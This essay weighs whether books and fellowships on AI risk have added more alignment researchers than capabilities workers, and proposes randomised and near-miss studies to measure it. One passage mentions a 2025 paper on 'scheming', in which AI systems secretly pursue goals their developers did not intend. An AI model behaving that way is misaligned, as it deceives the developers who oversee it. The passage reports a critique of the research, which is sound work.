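Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told a LessWrong interviewer the following year that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". In the summer of 2010, he and his co-founder Demis Hassabis had spoken at the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI. Hassabis has said that he hoped to meet the investor Peter Thiel there, because few other people would pay for such an ambitious project. Thiel and Tallinn, an early reader of Yudkowsky, were among DeepMind's first backers. The conference helped the founders find money,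 but both already wanted to build general AI before they attended, and Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence.

The written evidence is stronger for OpenAI. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a May email to Musk, later made public through a lawsuit, he wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Altman had accepted Bostrom's warning, but this reasoning led him to build the technology, and he and Musk announced OpenAI that December.

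In February 2023, Altman gave Yudkowsky even more credit, tweeting that he had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad human-like abilities.) He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Of these claims, Altman can speak with authority only about the one concerning OpenAI. He was also writing about a prominent critic of his company, and may have enjoyed the irony. Still, the remark fits what he had written in 2015, before he had any reason to tease Yudkowsky.

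Arguments about AI risk led Anthropic's founders to leave OpenAI and start their own company, but they stayed in the same profession. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic says they founded it because they expected AI to have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution and were not confident that this would go well. Tallinn led its first large funding round. Anthropic gave safety researchers another place to work, but it also became another strong competitor to OpenAI.

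These statements show that risk writing and events influenced all three foundings, but not how much later powerful AI would have arrived without them. Google was already investing heavily in neural networks. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, points out that Google introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, a year before OpenAI built its first GPT model on it. At that time, training a language model took only a handful of specialised chips, which a university could have afforded. Someone else might well have done what OpenAI did, perhaps a few years later, and that can reduce the blame for a harmful company just as it reduces the credit for a useful researcher who could have been replaced.

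### Whether recruitment has done more harm than good

In 2026, a commenter on Bergal's article wrote that if the foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count as results of efforts to recruit people to work on AI risk, those efforts have probably done much more harm than good so far. The commenter was not sure that the foundings should count.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it plausible but not obvious that the overall effect had been negative. He argued that if the costs are counted this broadly, the benefits must be too. These include a long public record of people worrying about the problem for altruistic reasons, and a community that others turn to when they want to understand AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the time lost through the three companies.

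Bergal agreed, for similar reasons. She doubted that the companies had brought powerful AI forward enough to deprive society of much useful preparation. She thought that without the movement, people would be facing the same dangers with less understanding and less time to prepare. She also expected future recruits to speed up AI much less than the early ones may have, because so much money and talent now go into AI for other reasons.

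Habryka's rule about counting both sides broadly is fair, but it does not show which side is larger. Bergal's point about the future is more persuasive, since one more engineer makes less difference in a large industry than in a small one. But her point does little to excuse the period when HPMOR, *Superintelligence* and the Singularity Summits were most influential and a few founders could matter a great deal.

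Habryka also objected to judging all recruitment together. He expects recruitment efforts to do harm if they mostly send people to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and to do good if they put people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. By this standard, the same book could do good when a university group hands it out and harm when an AI company uses it to attract engineers.

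In 2023 MATS estimated that one typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten typical capabilities researchers, because much capabilities work, such as image generation, seemed to matter little and safety had more easy discoveries left. In the 2026 discussion, Kidd wrote that the break-even ratio was probably closer to one safety researcher per 100 capabilities researchers, though he did not consider one to ten crazy. He also reported that MATS alumni working in safety outnumbered those in capabilities by eight to one.

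If eight such alumni work in safety, each doing one unit of good, and a ninth works in capabilities, doing h units of harm, the net benefit is 8 − h. At Kidd's ratio of one to 100, h is 0.01 and the net benefit is 7.99. At one to ten, h is 0.1 and the net benefit is 7.9. The programme would do net harm only if h were greater than 8.

Another commenter gave a reason why h might be small. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, one more person increases the first group by 0.01% and the second by 0.1%. If the same percentage increase matters equally in both groups, h is 0.1. Even a programme that sent 500 people to each side would reduce the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers from 10:1 to 7:1. But the ratio may not be what matters, because 500 more capabilities researchers could still make dangerous systems arrive sooner and leave safety researchers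 less time.

The eight-to-one figure also depends on definitions. In the tally of nine fellowships, about 4.5% of alumni worked at leading AI companies outside explicit safety teams, and those in safety outnumbered them by about 18 to one. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or the control of AI systems, 29% were doing alignment research independently and 1.4% worked on capabilities, a ratio of about 56 to one. One of the alumni who chose the capabilities label, quoted in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, described working on "alignment and pretraining". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, so this person could reasonably be counted in either group.

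None of these ratios measures a counterfactual effect. MATS argued in 2023 that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical fellow was already a graduate student in a technical subject and only a tenth were undergraduates. MATS also paid much less than an industry internship, partly to discourage people who mainly wanted a career in AI. Accepting a fellow who went into capabilities did no harm if that fellow would have done so anyway. If a fellow in safety would otherwise have gone into capabilities, MATS added a researcher to safety and removed one from capabilities.

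Readers of a popular book have not gone through this selection, and nobody knows how they divide between safety and other work. As a pessimistic case, suppose that those who enter AI divide like the staff of the four companies in Glass.ai's count, with one in safety for every 28 others, and that all the others do capabilities work. If each capabilities worker does a tenth as much harm as a safety worker does good, the 28 do 2.8 units of harm for each unit of good, and the book does net harm. If each does a hundredth as much, the 28 do 0.28 units of harm, and the book does net good. Both of these ratios, which are Kidd's, make MATS look beneficial, but they could give opposite answers for a book.

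The estimates for typical researchers also leave out founders. Suppose the companies that communication about AI risk helped create had added 10,000 capabilities researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else. If one safety researcher makes up for 100 capabilities researchers, it would take 100 safety researchers to offset them. If one makes up for only ten, it would take 1,000, about the size of the whole AI safety field in 2025. The figure of 10,000 is invented and probably too high, because many of these people would have worked on AI anyway, at Google or elsewhere.

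Another objection concerns the eight alumni in safety. A commenter argued that techniques which make present systems behave well can speed up capabilities, and may not work on much more powerful systems. In a well-known example, researchers including Paul Christiano developed methods for training AI on human feedback partly to make it safer, and OpenAI later used such methods to turn a language model into ChatGPT. If half of the eight did more to advance capabilities than safety, and each did as much harm as an ordinary capabilities researcher, the calculation would be 4 − 5h. This is still positive at h = 0.1, but negative when h is above 0.8. The disagreement therefore depends much less on where alumni work than on how much harm one more capabilities researcher does, which nobody has measured.

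### People put off

Communication can also make people less likely to enter the field. Bergal says recruitment can do harm, for example by misrepresenting the ideas or alienating potential sympathisers, though she thinks the benefits have been much larger.

Rose reports that respondents to the 2020 survey disliked sources linked to the rationality community more often than other sources, and more often said these had reduced their positive impact. There were exceptions, and some of the same sources had a high net score. The published results do not show whether respondents objected to the argument that AI is dangerous, the writers' tone, or people they had met in the community. The results also leave out anyone the community had driven away completely.

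Academics are the group most often said to have stayed away. Critch and Krueger blamed sensational media coverage for deterring some of them, but gave no figures. They listed it as only one of four reasons why researchers had written so little technical work on extinction risk from AI. The other reasons, such as computer scientists' habit of not discussing the harm their work might do, could also explain why so little was written.

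Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". If so, the more eagerly a student recommends Yudkowsky to a professor, the more suspicious the professor may become. Saphra also says that safety has since become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, so whatever deterred academics earlier does not seem to be keeping today's students away.

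Some of the distrust concerns the working habits of people in AI safety. They often publish on LessWrong rather than at academic conferences, and Krueger has written that some claims there make established researchers think the site's users are confident about things they barely understand. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, ignore earlier academic work and rediscover known methods. Both habits make it harder for the field to win over people who could supervise its students.

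Scholars have also criticised how narrow the community is. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. The paper says that a small, overlapping set of authors from a "tight-knit community" wrote most of the work claiming to find such behaviour, and it warns of bias and groupthink. Its authors take the danger seriously and want better evidence for it. They criticise how researchers interpret results, which does not establish that narrow recruitment drove anyone away. But if communication mainly attracts people who already find the argument convincing, recruitment may be one source of the bias.

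MATS's recruitment in 2023 shows how such a community can keep drawing new members from its own circles. It advertised mainly by word of mouth, on AI safety discussion channels and job boards, and on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. For that summer's programme, it also tried a tweet and a mention on Rob Miles's video channels. It expected this wider advertising to make the average applicant somewhat weaker, but neither the tweet nor the mention had yet brought a large influx of applicants.

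Hiring can exclude outsiders in a similar way. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that five people on the employers' side described questions that were supposed to test a candidate's values but instead tested familiarity with the community, such as which events the candidate had attended. A reader with more than 20 years in public health commented that several people had told her former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. But the people MATS interviewed were looking for candidates with government experience.

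When an established academic dismisses alignment as a subject for cranks, the field could lose a mentor as well as a researcher, and it is now short of mentors. Such a professor might have supervised five doctoral students on alignment. There is no estimate of how many such professors there were.

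## How the net effect could be measured

To judge what a book did for alignment research, someone would have to count the researchers it added, then subtract those it put off and the harm done by readers who went into capabilities work because of it. The sum is short:

Net effect = (R × a × s) − (R × d × s) − (R × c × t × h)

- R is the number of people the book reaches.
- a is the share of them who get a post in alignment research because of the book.
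- s is the share of those posts that nobody equally good would otherwise have filled.
- d is the share who would have entered alignment research but stay out because of the book.
- c is the share who go into capabilities work because of the book.
- t is the share of those capabilities posts that nobody equally good would otherwise have filled.
- h is the harm one extra capabilities worker does, as a fraction of the good one extra alignment researcher does.

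Suppose a book reaches 500,000 people. It puts off one would-be alignment researcher in every 100,000 readers, or five people, and leads one reader in 5,000, or 100 people, to go into capabilities work. Half of those 100 take jobs that somebody else would have done just as well, and each of the other 50 does a tenth as much harm as an alignment researcher does good, so the capabilities term is 5. All these numbers are invented, and they stay the same in every column below, where only a and s change.

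| | Cautious | Middle | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who enter because of the book (a) | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Posts not otherwise filled (s) | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Researchers added | 5 | 20 | 140 |
| Researchers lost because the book put them off | −1 | −2 | −3.5 |
| Harm from capabilities work | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Net effect | −1 | 13 | 131.5 |

The hopeful estimate is ten times the middle one, and the cautious estimate is negative. None of the values for a or s is unreasonable, since nobody has measured what share of readers change career because of a book, and people who hire for the field disagree about how easily they could replace a junior researcher. The result also depends on h. If an extra capabilities worker does a hundredth as much harm as a researcher does good, the cautious estimate rises from −1 to 3.5.

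The formula leaves out jobs that readers create, for example by donating, and these would need a separate count. It also leaves out readers who would have entered the field anyway but enter sooner because of the book.

### What the training programmes publish

Training fellowships should be easier to evaluate than books, because their organisers know which applicants took part. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 training programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp, and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. The auditor used AI to find the programmes' claims and checked every figure against the original pages.

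| What the programme publishes | Programmes (of 17) |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside its main figure | 2 |

Together, these programmes had received at least $70 million. Those that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking the participants. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, reported that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such a role or say how many graduates the percentage was based on. Talos, a policy fellowship, gave its figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations.

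A success rate based on a survey can be misleading if the response rate is missing. If 100 people take a course, 40 answer the survey and 30 of those have relevant jobs, the programme can report a success rate of 75%. The true rate could be from 30%, if nobody else found such a job, to 90%, if everyone else did.

MATS, one of the more open programmes, disclosed that 46% of its alumni had answered its survey and that 30% of alumni would have taken part without any stipend. The auditor thought the 30% figure might be the most important number in the MATS report, because people that keen would probably have entered alignment research anyway. That goes a little too far, because someone willing to work unpaid may still lack a mentor, which MATS provides.

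Ryan Kidd of MATS replied in the comments that the fellowship mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible. It picks the strongest applicants, some of whom would have entered the field without it. He cited a survey from two years earlier in which 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. In that survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The 78% figure would be more useful if MATS separated "possibly" from "probably", since a cautious respondent could choose "possibly" in almost any case.

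Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. The funder may therefore know more than the audit could find, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning. The auditor had noticed that AI Safety Camp, which has a small budget, was the only programme to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Kidd suspected that it did so because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to. ML4Good published its own assessment shortly after reading the audit and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

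### Accepted applicants and near misses

The auditor proposed a study that could use records the programmes already have. Most programmes score their applicants and accept those above some cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are probably about equally able, so a later difference between the two groups is probably due to the programme. In the full version of this method, called regression discontinuity, statisticians plot each applicant's outcome against their application score and look for a jump at the cutoff.

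The main outcome would be whether each applicant was working full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. The researcher could find this out for most applicants from LinkedIn and conference proceedings, without relying on a survey that many rejected applicants would ignore.

The method depends on scores near the cutoff being close to arbitrary, and there is some evidence that they are. When a senior researcher later re-rated the promise of 60 junior researchers, the average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point out of ten. The two who had done best had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

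A near-miss comparison estimates a programme's effect on people close to the cutoff, not its average effect on everyone it accepts. A commenter with experience at ML4Good said that a cohort of 15 was mostly for the benefit of its best three members. The auditor answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed on their own, so the programme may make the most difference to people near the cutoff. Marius Hobbhahn believes that Apollo would not exist without MATS, which suggests otherwise, at least for founders. For a funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places, though, people near the cutoff are the right ones to study.

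Rejected applicants can also join another fellowship. If half of those MATS narrowly rejects go to ARENA or a similar programme, the comparison shows how much better MATS is than the alternatives, which will be less than the effect of training compared with none. Pooling data from several programmes would help, since the researcher could then compare people who got into at least one with people who got into none.

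Other commenters wanted MATS to go further and, for one round, choose at random among its best applicants. Kidd objected that there may be only a few years before AI reaches human level, so the field shouldn't risk a weaker cohort. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and they would not accept people picked by lottery. The most valuable results, such as new organisations, take another six to 18 months to appear. These are fair objections to a lottery, but the auditor pointed out that the near-miss study doesn't need one. MATS would select its fellows as before, and someone would look up what happened to the people it rejected.

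### Books have no list of applicants

Publishers know how many copies of a book they sold but not who read it, so a researcher who wants to compare readers with non-readers has to find both groups. The researcher will usually find readers in places where people already care about AI.

Even with two perfect lists, readers would differ from non-readers because they chose to read the book. Applicants whom a fellowship narrowly rejected wanted the same thing as those it accepted, but most people who haven't read a book never wanted to.

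Researchers who study other careers have dealt with this by choosing the audience themselves. Their results can't be used to estimate how many people a book on AI risk would recruit, because they come from ordinary university subjects that thousands of students choose every year. But the studies do provide well-tested designs and some warnings about which results to trust.

### Scientists in the classroom

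*How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?* (Breda, Grenet and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments. In the 2015–16 school year, 56 women who worked in science made one-hour visits to classes in 98 high schools around Paris. Each school put forward several classes, and the researchers randomly chose half of them to get a visit. The sample was 19,451 students in grade 10 and the science track of grade 12. The researchers surveyed them one to six months later, then used official records to see what they went on to study.

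The visits improved students' opinion of scientific careers in both grades. Among girls, a combined score for these opinions rose by about 0.25 standard deviations in grade 10 and 0.3 in grade 12. But the grade 10 girls were no more likely to choose the science track the following year. In the control group 35.5% chose it, and the visits lowered that share by 0.2 percentage points, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

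In grade 12, the share of girls who went on to selective STEM courses rose by 3.1 percentage points from 11.0%. The share who chose male-dominated subjects, such as mathematics, physics and computer science, rose by 3.4 percentage points from 16.6%. About one girl for every two classes chose a different field of study, and most of these girls were already strong in mathematics.

If Breda and colleagues had stopped at the survey, the visits would have looked like a success in both grades. Most research on communication about AI risk has gone no further than surveys. The study also suggests that the older girls acted on what they had heard because they were about to choose a degree. The younger girls were choosing a track for grade 11, and many girls take the science track without planning a scientific career because it keeps nearly every option open. A book on AI risk may likewise have the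 most effect on a student who is about to choose a thesis topic or a first job.

The visits also had an unwanted side effect, making students more likely to agree that "women do not really like science", by 4 to 10 points depending on grade and sex. The talks had told them how few women worked in science, and some students apparently came up with their own explanation. An author who stresses how few people work on alignment could similarly lead readers to think that sensible people must have looked into the subject and decided against it.

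A smaller experiment found a much larger effect. Porter and Serra, in *Gender Differences in the Choice of Major*, arranged for two successful female graduates of Southern Methodist University in Texas to speak to introductory economics classes in spring 2016. Two female students had helped choose them for their jobs, charisma and communication skills. Each graduate spoke for about 15 minutes in four classes picked at random from ten. Nearly all the same classes had run the year before, so the researchers could compare the change between years in the visited classes with the change in the others. The share of women who majored in economics rose by 8 percentage points from 9%, almost doubling.

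Only four of ten classes were randomly chosen for visits, and the two groups did not match well. Women made up 38% of students in the visited classes and 51% in the rest, and the women in the visited classes had slightly lower grades. Porter and Serra adjusted for such differences and for the small number of classes, but one unusually keen class could still have strongly affected the result.

A later study of alumni speakers in introductory economics found a smaller effect. In *The impacts of same and opposite gender alumni speakers*, Patnaik, Pauley and colleagues (2024) found that talks by men and women raised the share of students taking the next economics course by 1.7 to 2.1 points, or 9–12%. The rise for women on the equivalent course in Texas was 11 points. Part of the gap arises because the Texas figure covers only women. According to the abstract of an earlier version, which appears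 in Marginal Revolution's *The Impacts of Same and Opposite Gender Alumni Speakers* (2023), female speakers raised women's enrolment by 40%, still less than half the proportional rise in Texas. Someone who had planned a national campaign based on the Texas study would have expected too large an effect.

Porter and Serra also checked what the women would otherwise have studied. Most of the additional economics students seem to have come from the humanities, and the number of women in science, business and finance did not fall. The same check would matter a lot for alignment research, because recruiting someone who would otherwise have worked on preventing pandemics takes them away from another important cause.

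*Role models in movies* (Riley, 2021) reports a randomised trial of a film. Ugandan students who were about to sit national exams were randomly assigned to watch either *Queen of Katwe*, about a girl from a poor part of Kampala who succeeds at chess, or a different film as a placebo. A week later, 85% of the younger students who had seen *Queen of Katwe* passed mathematics, compared with 73% of those who had seen the placebo. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their experiments, also reports that girls who saw *Queen of Katwe* were more likely to stay in education in later years. An exam result a week later is much easier to influence than a career, but a placebo would also be useful in a trial of a book. Because both groups get something enjoyable, any difference between them must come from the content.

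### Watergate and the journalism schools

The story that Watergate filled America's journalism schools shows the risk of relying on career histories. Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein of the Washington Post investigated the 1972 break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. President Nixon resigned in 1974, and a film about the two reporters, *All the President's Men*, came out in 1976. Many people believe that the reporting and the film drew a generation into journalism, and plenty of journalists say this happened to them.

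The number of journalism students did grow, but the growth began too early for the burglary or the film to have started it. Schudson (1992), in *A Study in Mythology*, found that undergraduate degrees in journalism had already doubled between 1967 and 1972, the year of the burglary. The number kept rising at the same pace until the mid-1970s and levelled off late in the decade, when students inspired by the film should have been arriving.

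Media Myth Alert's *Assessing the propellant effect* (2012) cites two further studies that reached the same conclusion. One, from 1988, found that the boom in journalism enrolments had begun at least five years before the burglary. The other, from 1995, found no evidence that Watergate had affected enrolments. It attributed the growth mostly to women, who were attending university in record numbers and found journalism appealing. The BBC's *Five media myths of Watergate* gives the same explanation.

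These studies don't prove that Watergate had no effect. Schudson points out that growth might have slowed sooner without it, and that some aspiring reporters study history or literature instead. He lists other influences from the same years, including Vietnam, rising salaries and new openings for women, and thinks Watergate's effect can't be separated from theirs.

The journalists who credit Woodward and Bernstein may also be right about their own lives. If a journalism school has 100 places and the film persuades 50 more people to apply, some of those 50 will get in and will truthfully say that the film made them reporters, but the school will still produce 100 graduates. It is just as easy to believe that *Superintelligence* drew people into alignment research, and technical work on AI safety was also growing before ChatGPT made the subject famous.

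### Four studies worth running

The most direct way to test a book's effect would be to send it to people at random. A researcher could invite students of mathematics and computer science to enter a draw for free popular science books, and ask everyone who enters for permission to follow their careers. Half of them, chosen at random, would get a book about AI risk, such as *Human Compatible*, and the rest a book about something else. After two years and again after five, the researcher would look up where they all worked.

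This would measure a and d together, because the difference between the groups is the number who entered because of the book minus the number it put off. A survey of people in the field can only find those who entered. The same data would also show whether more recipients had gone into capabilities work, so the study could detect harm from the book as well as its effect on recruitment.

The draw would measure the effect of receiving a book, which is smaller than the effect of reading it. It would also miss people who never opened a copy but were put off by an enthusiastic friend, and it could not measure any effect on donors or politicians.

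Translations could provide a cheaper test. If a publisher plans editions in ten languages over three years, it could choose the order at random. Researchers would then check whether applications to online courses and fellowships rise in each country after its edition comes out, but not in countries still waiting for theirs. Random order matters because publishers otherwise translate first into languages with the most eager readers, which would make a book look more effective than it was. One limitation is that many of the best students read English and won't wait for the translation.

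*What Makes a Role Model?* (Bamert 2024), a Swiss study, shows that staggered timing can be used to measure an effect even without a lottery. It linked talks by scientists and engineers, given at 183 events in 83 high schools, to the records of 350,000 school leavers. Students who left school in the year of an event were 0.95 percentage points more likely to study a STEM subject than those who left the same schools in other years, after allowing for national trends. They were also 0.89 percentage points more likely to have a STEM degree within six years, which is rare evidence that a day of talks can make a difference years later. But Bamert needed a national register to detect this effect, even though about a quarter of the students chose STEM subjects anyway. A study of ten translations might detect a rise in course sign-ups, but probably not in the number of researchers.

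University groups could do something similar on a smaller scale. Many already give away books, and a funder could randomly decide which groups get them this year and which next year.

The near-miss comparison would estimate how much difference the fellowships make. It wouldn't measure a book's effect directly, but if the fellowships make a large difference, a book that leads people to apply for them is more valuable.

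None of these studies measures s, the share of posts that nobody equally good would otherwise have filled. Measuring it requires asking employers. The auditor suggested a very short survey at the time of each hire, asking who else was on the final list and what the organisation would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. Employers could say whether they would have hired the runner-up, advertised again or left the post empty, and how much worse the runner-up would have been. It is better to ask at once, because a year later the employer will have got used to the person it chose and forgotten the others.

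Employers may exaggerate how much better their hire was than the runner-up. They also don't know what happened to the runner-up, who may have taken another safety job and displaced a third person. A researcher could follow a sample of these chains of displacement until somebody leaves the field or fills a post that would have stayed empty. The researcher could also check employers' answers against vacancy records, since an organisation that can't replace its staff should have posts that stay open for months.

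### How many readers a study would need

Few people become alignment researchers, so a study of a book needs a lot of participants. Suppose that 0.5% of a group of strong technical students would enter the field anyway, and that a book raises this to 1%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the book. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect of this size. With p₁ = 0.005 and p₂ = 0.01, each group needs 7.84 × 0.014875 ÷ 0.000025, or about 4,700 people.

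With 4,700 in each group, the researcher would expect about 23 or 24 entrants without the book and 47 with it. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such numbers by about eight. In a study a tenth of the size, the researcher would expect two or three entrants without the book and about five with it, and couldn't distinguish that difference from chance.

The number depends heavily on what the study counts and whom it includes. The rates below are again invented.

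| What the study compares | Rate without | Rate with | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong technical students who enter the field | 0.5% | 1% | 4,700 |
| The same, if only a third of recipients read the book | 0.5% | 0.67% | 33,000 |
| General readers who enter the field | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 |
| Strong technical students who apply for a fellowship | 5% | 10% | 430 |
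| Near misses and accepted fellows who get a safety job | 50% | 70% | 90 |

An experiment is therefore feasible among technical students, provided that most recipients read the book, but not among the general public unless the book's effect is enormous. The Russian project's 5,500 spare copies of HPMOR would be enough for one of the two groups, but the project would have to find many more students than the 1,500 it reached in its first two years.

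Capabilities jobs are more common than alignment jobs, so a harmful effect could be easier to detect than a helpful one. If 10% of the students would go into capabilities work anyway, about 3,800 students in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 12%. That rise is two extra people per hundred readers, compared with half a person per hundred for alignment research, so a book could still have a smaller harmful effect that the study would miss.

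Randomising whole universities would require more students, because students at the same university resemble and influence one another. With 100 students per university and a correlation of only 0.01 between their outcomes, the study would need about twice as many students as it would if they were randomised individually.

The near-miss study needs far fewer people because, under these assumptions, half of them would get a safety job anyway. If MATS compared the last 30 people it accepted in each cohort with the first 30 it rejected, three cohorts would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who get safety jobs. Detecting a rise to 60% would take about 385 people in each group, and a full regression discontinuity would need even more. The auditor therefore recommended pooling the programmes.

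### Delay, cost and consent

Careers take years to change. A study of university students could show after two years who had applied for fellowships, and after five who had jobs in the field. Neel Nanda found HPMOR at 14, and a study of readers that young would take about a decade. People who expect human-level AI within a few years have little reason to wait that long for results.

Application data arrives sooner and requires a smaller sample, but it can mislead in the same way as the French students' opinions. A sensible study would publish the application data early as a provisional result and keep following the same people. Near-miss data doesn't require this wait, because the programmes rejected many of the relevant applicants years ago.

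The mailing experiment would be fairly cheap. If a copy costs $15 to print and send, and looking up each person's career costs $10, then a study of 9,400 people would cost about $235,000. That is about 0.3% of the $70 million that the training programmes have received. If the book raised the rate from 0.5% to 1%, the study would also add about 23 people to the field, at roughly $10,000 each. If only a third of recipients read it, the study would need a larger sample, which would raise the cost to about $1.6 million.

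One commenter on the audit argued that young organisations shouldn't spend any money on evaluation, because their programmes obviously work and a good manager who listens to participants would improve them more than an evaluator would. That may be true of a small course deciding what to teach next week. But a funder can't rely on participant feedback to choose between a fellowship, a video channel and 10,000 free books, because all three will have satisfied participants. Kidd doubted that a trial of MATS would be worth the disruption, but listed a comparison of fellowships with academic grants and mass communication among the things people might learn from one.

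Denying a strong applicant a fellowship might do harm, unlike denying a student a free book that anyone can buy. One commenter suggested holding a lottery only among applicants whom the selectors can't reliably tell apart, announcing the rule in advance, and giving the losers a certificate showing that they qualified. That seems at least as fair as rejecting the same people over a meaningless difference in scores.

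The study would also need to protect applicants' privacy, because they gave the programmes their details to get a place and did not agree to have their careers tracked. The auditor recommended asking past applicants for consent or documenting a lawful reason for using their data, removing their names before the analysis, and adding a consent box to future application forms. However, if only successful applicants agree, the study will have the same bias as the surveys it is supposed to improve on.

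Researchers running a book experiment also have to decide how much to tell participants. If they say in the invitation that they want to know whether a book about AI risk changes careers, students may read the book differently or try to give the expected answers. Breda and colleagues presented their questionnaire as a general survey of attitudes to science. A similar description would work here, as long as the students know that they are in an experiment and that someone will look up their jobs later. If participants are under 18, the researchers should ask for their parents' consent as well.

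Whoever runs such a study will probably want a particular answer, because the people with the books, the scores and the money mostly work in AI safety. A commenter on the audit worried that a programme could analyse its own data and release it only if the result was flattering. The researchers could prevent this by publishing their definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the data. Whoever classifies jobs as alignment research, capabilities work or neither should not know who got the book.
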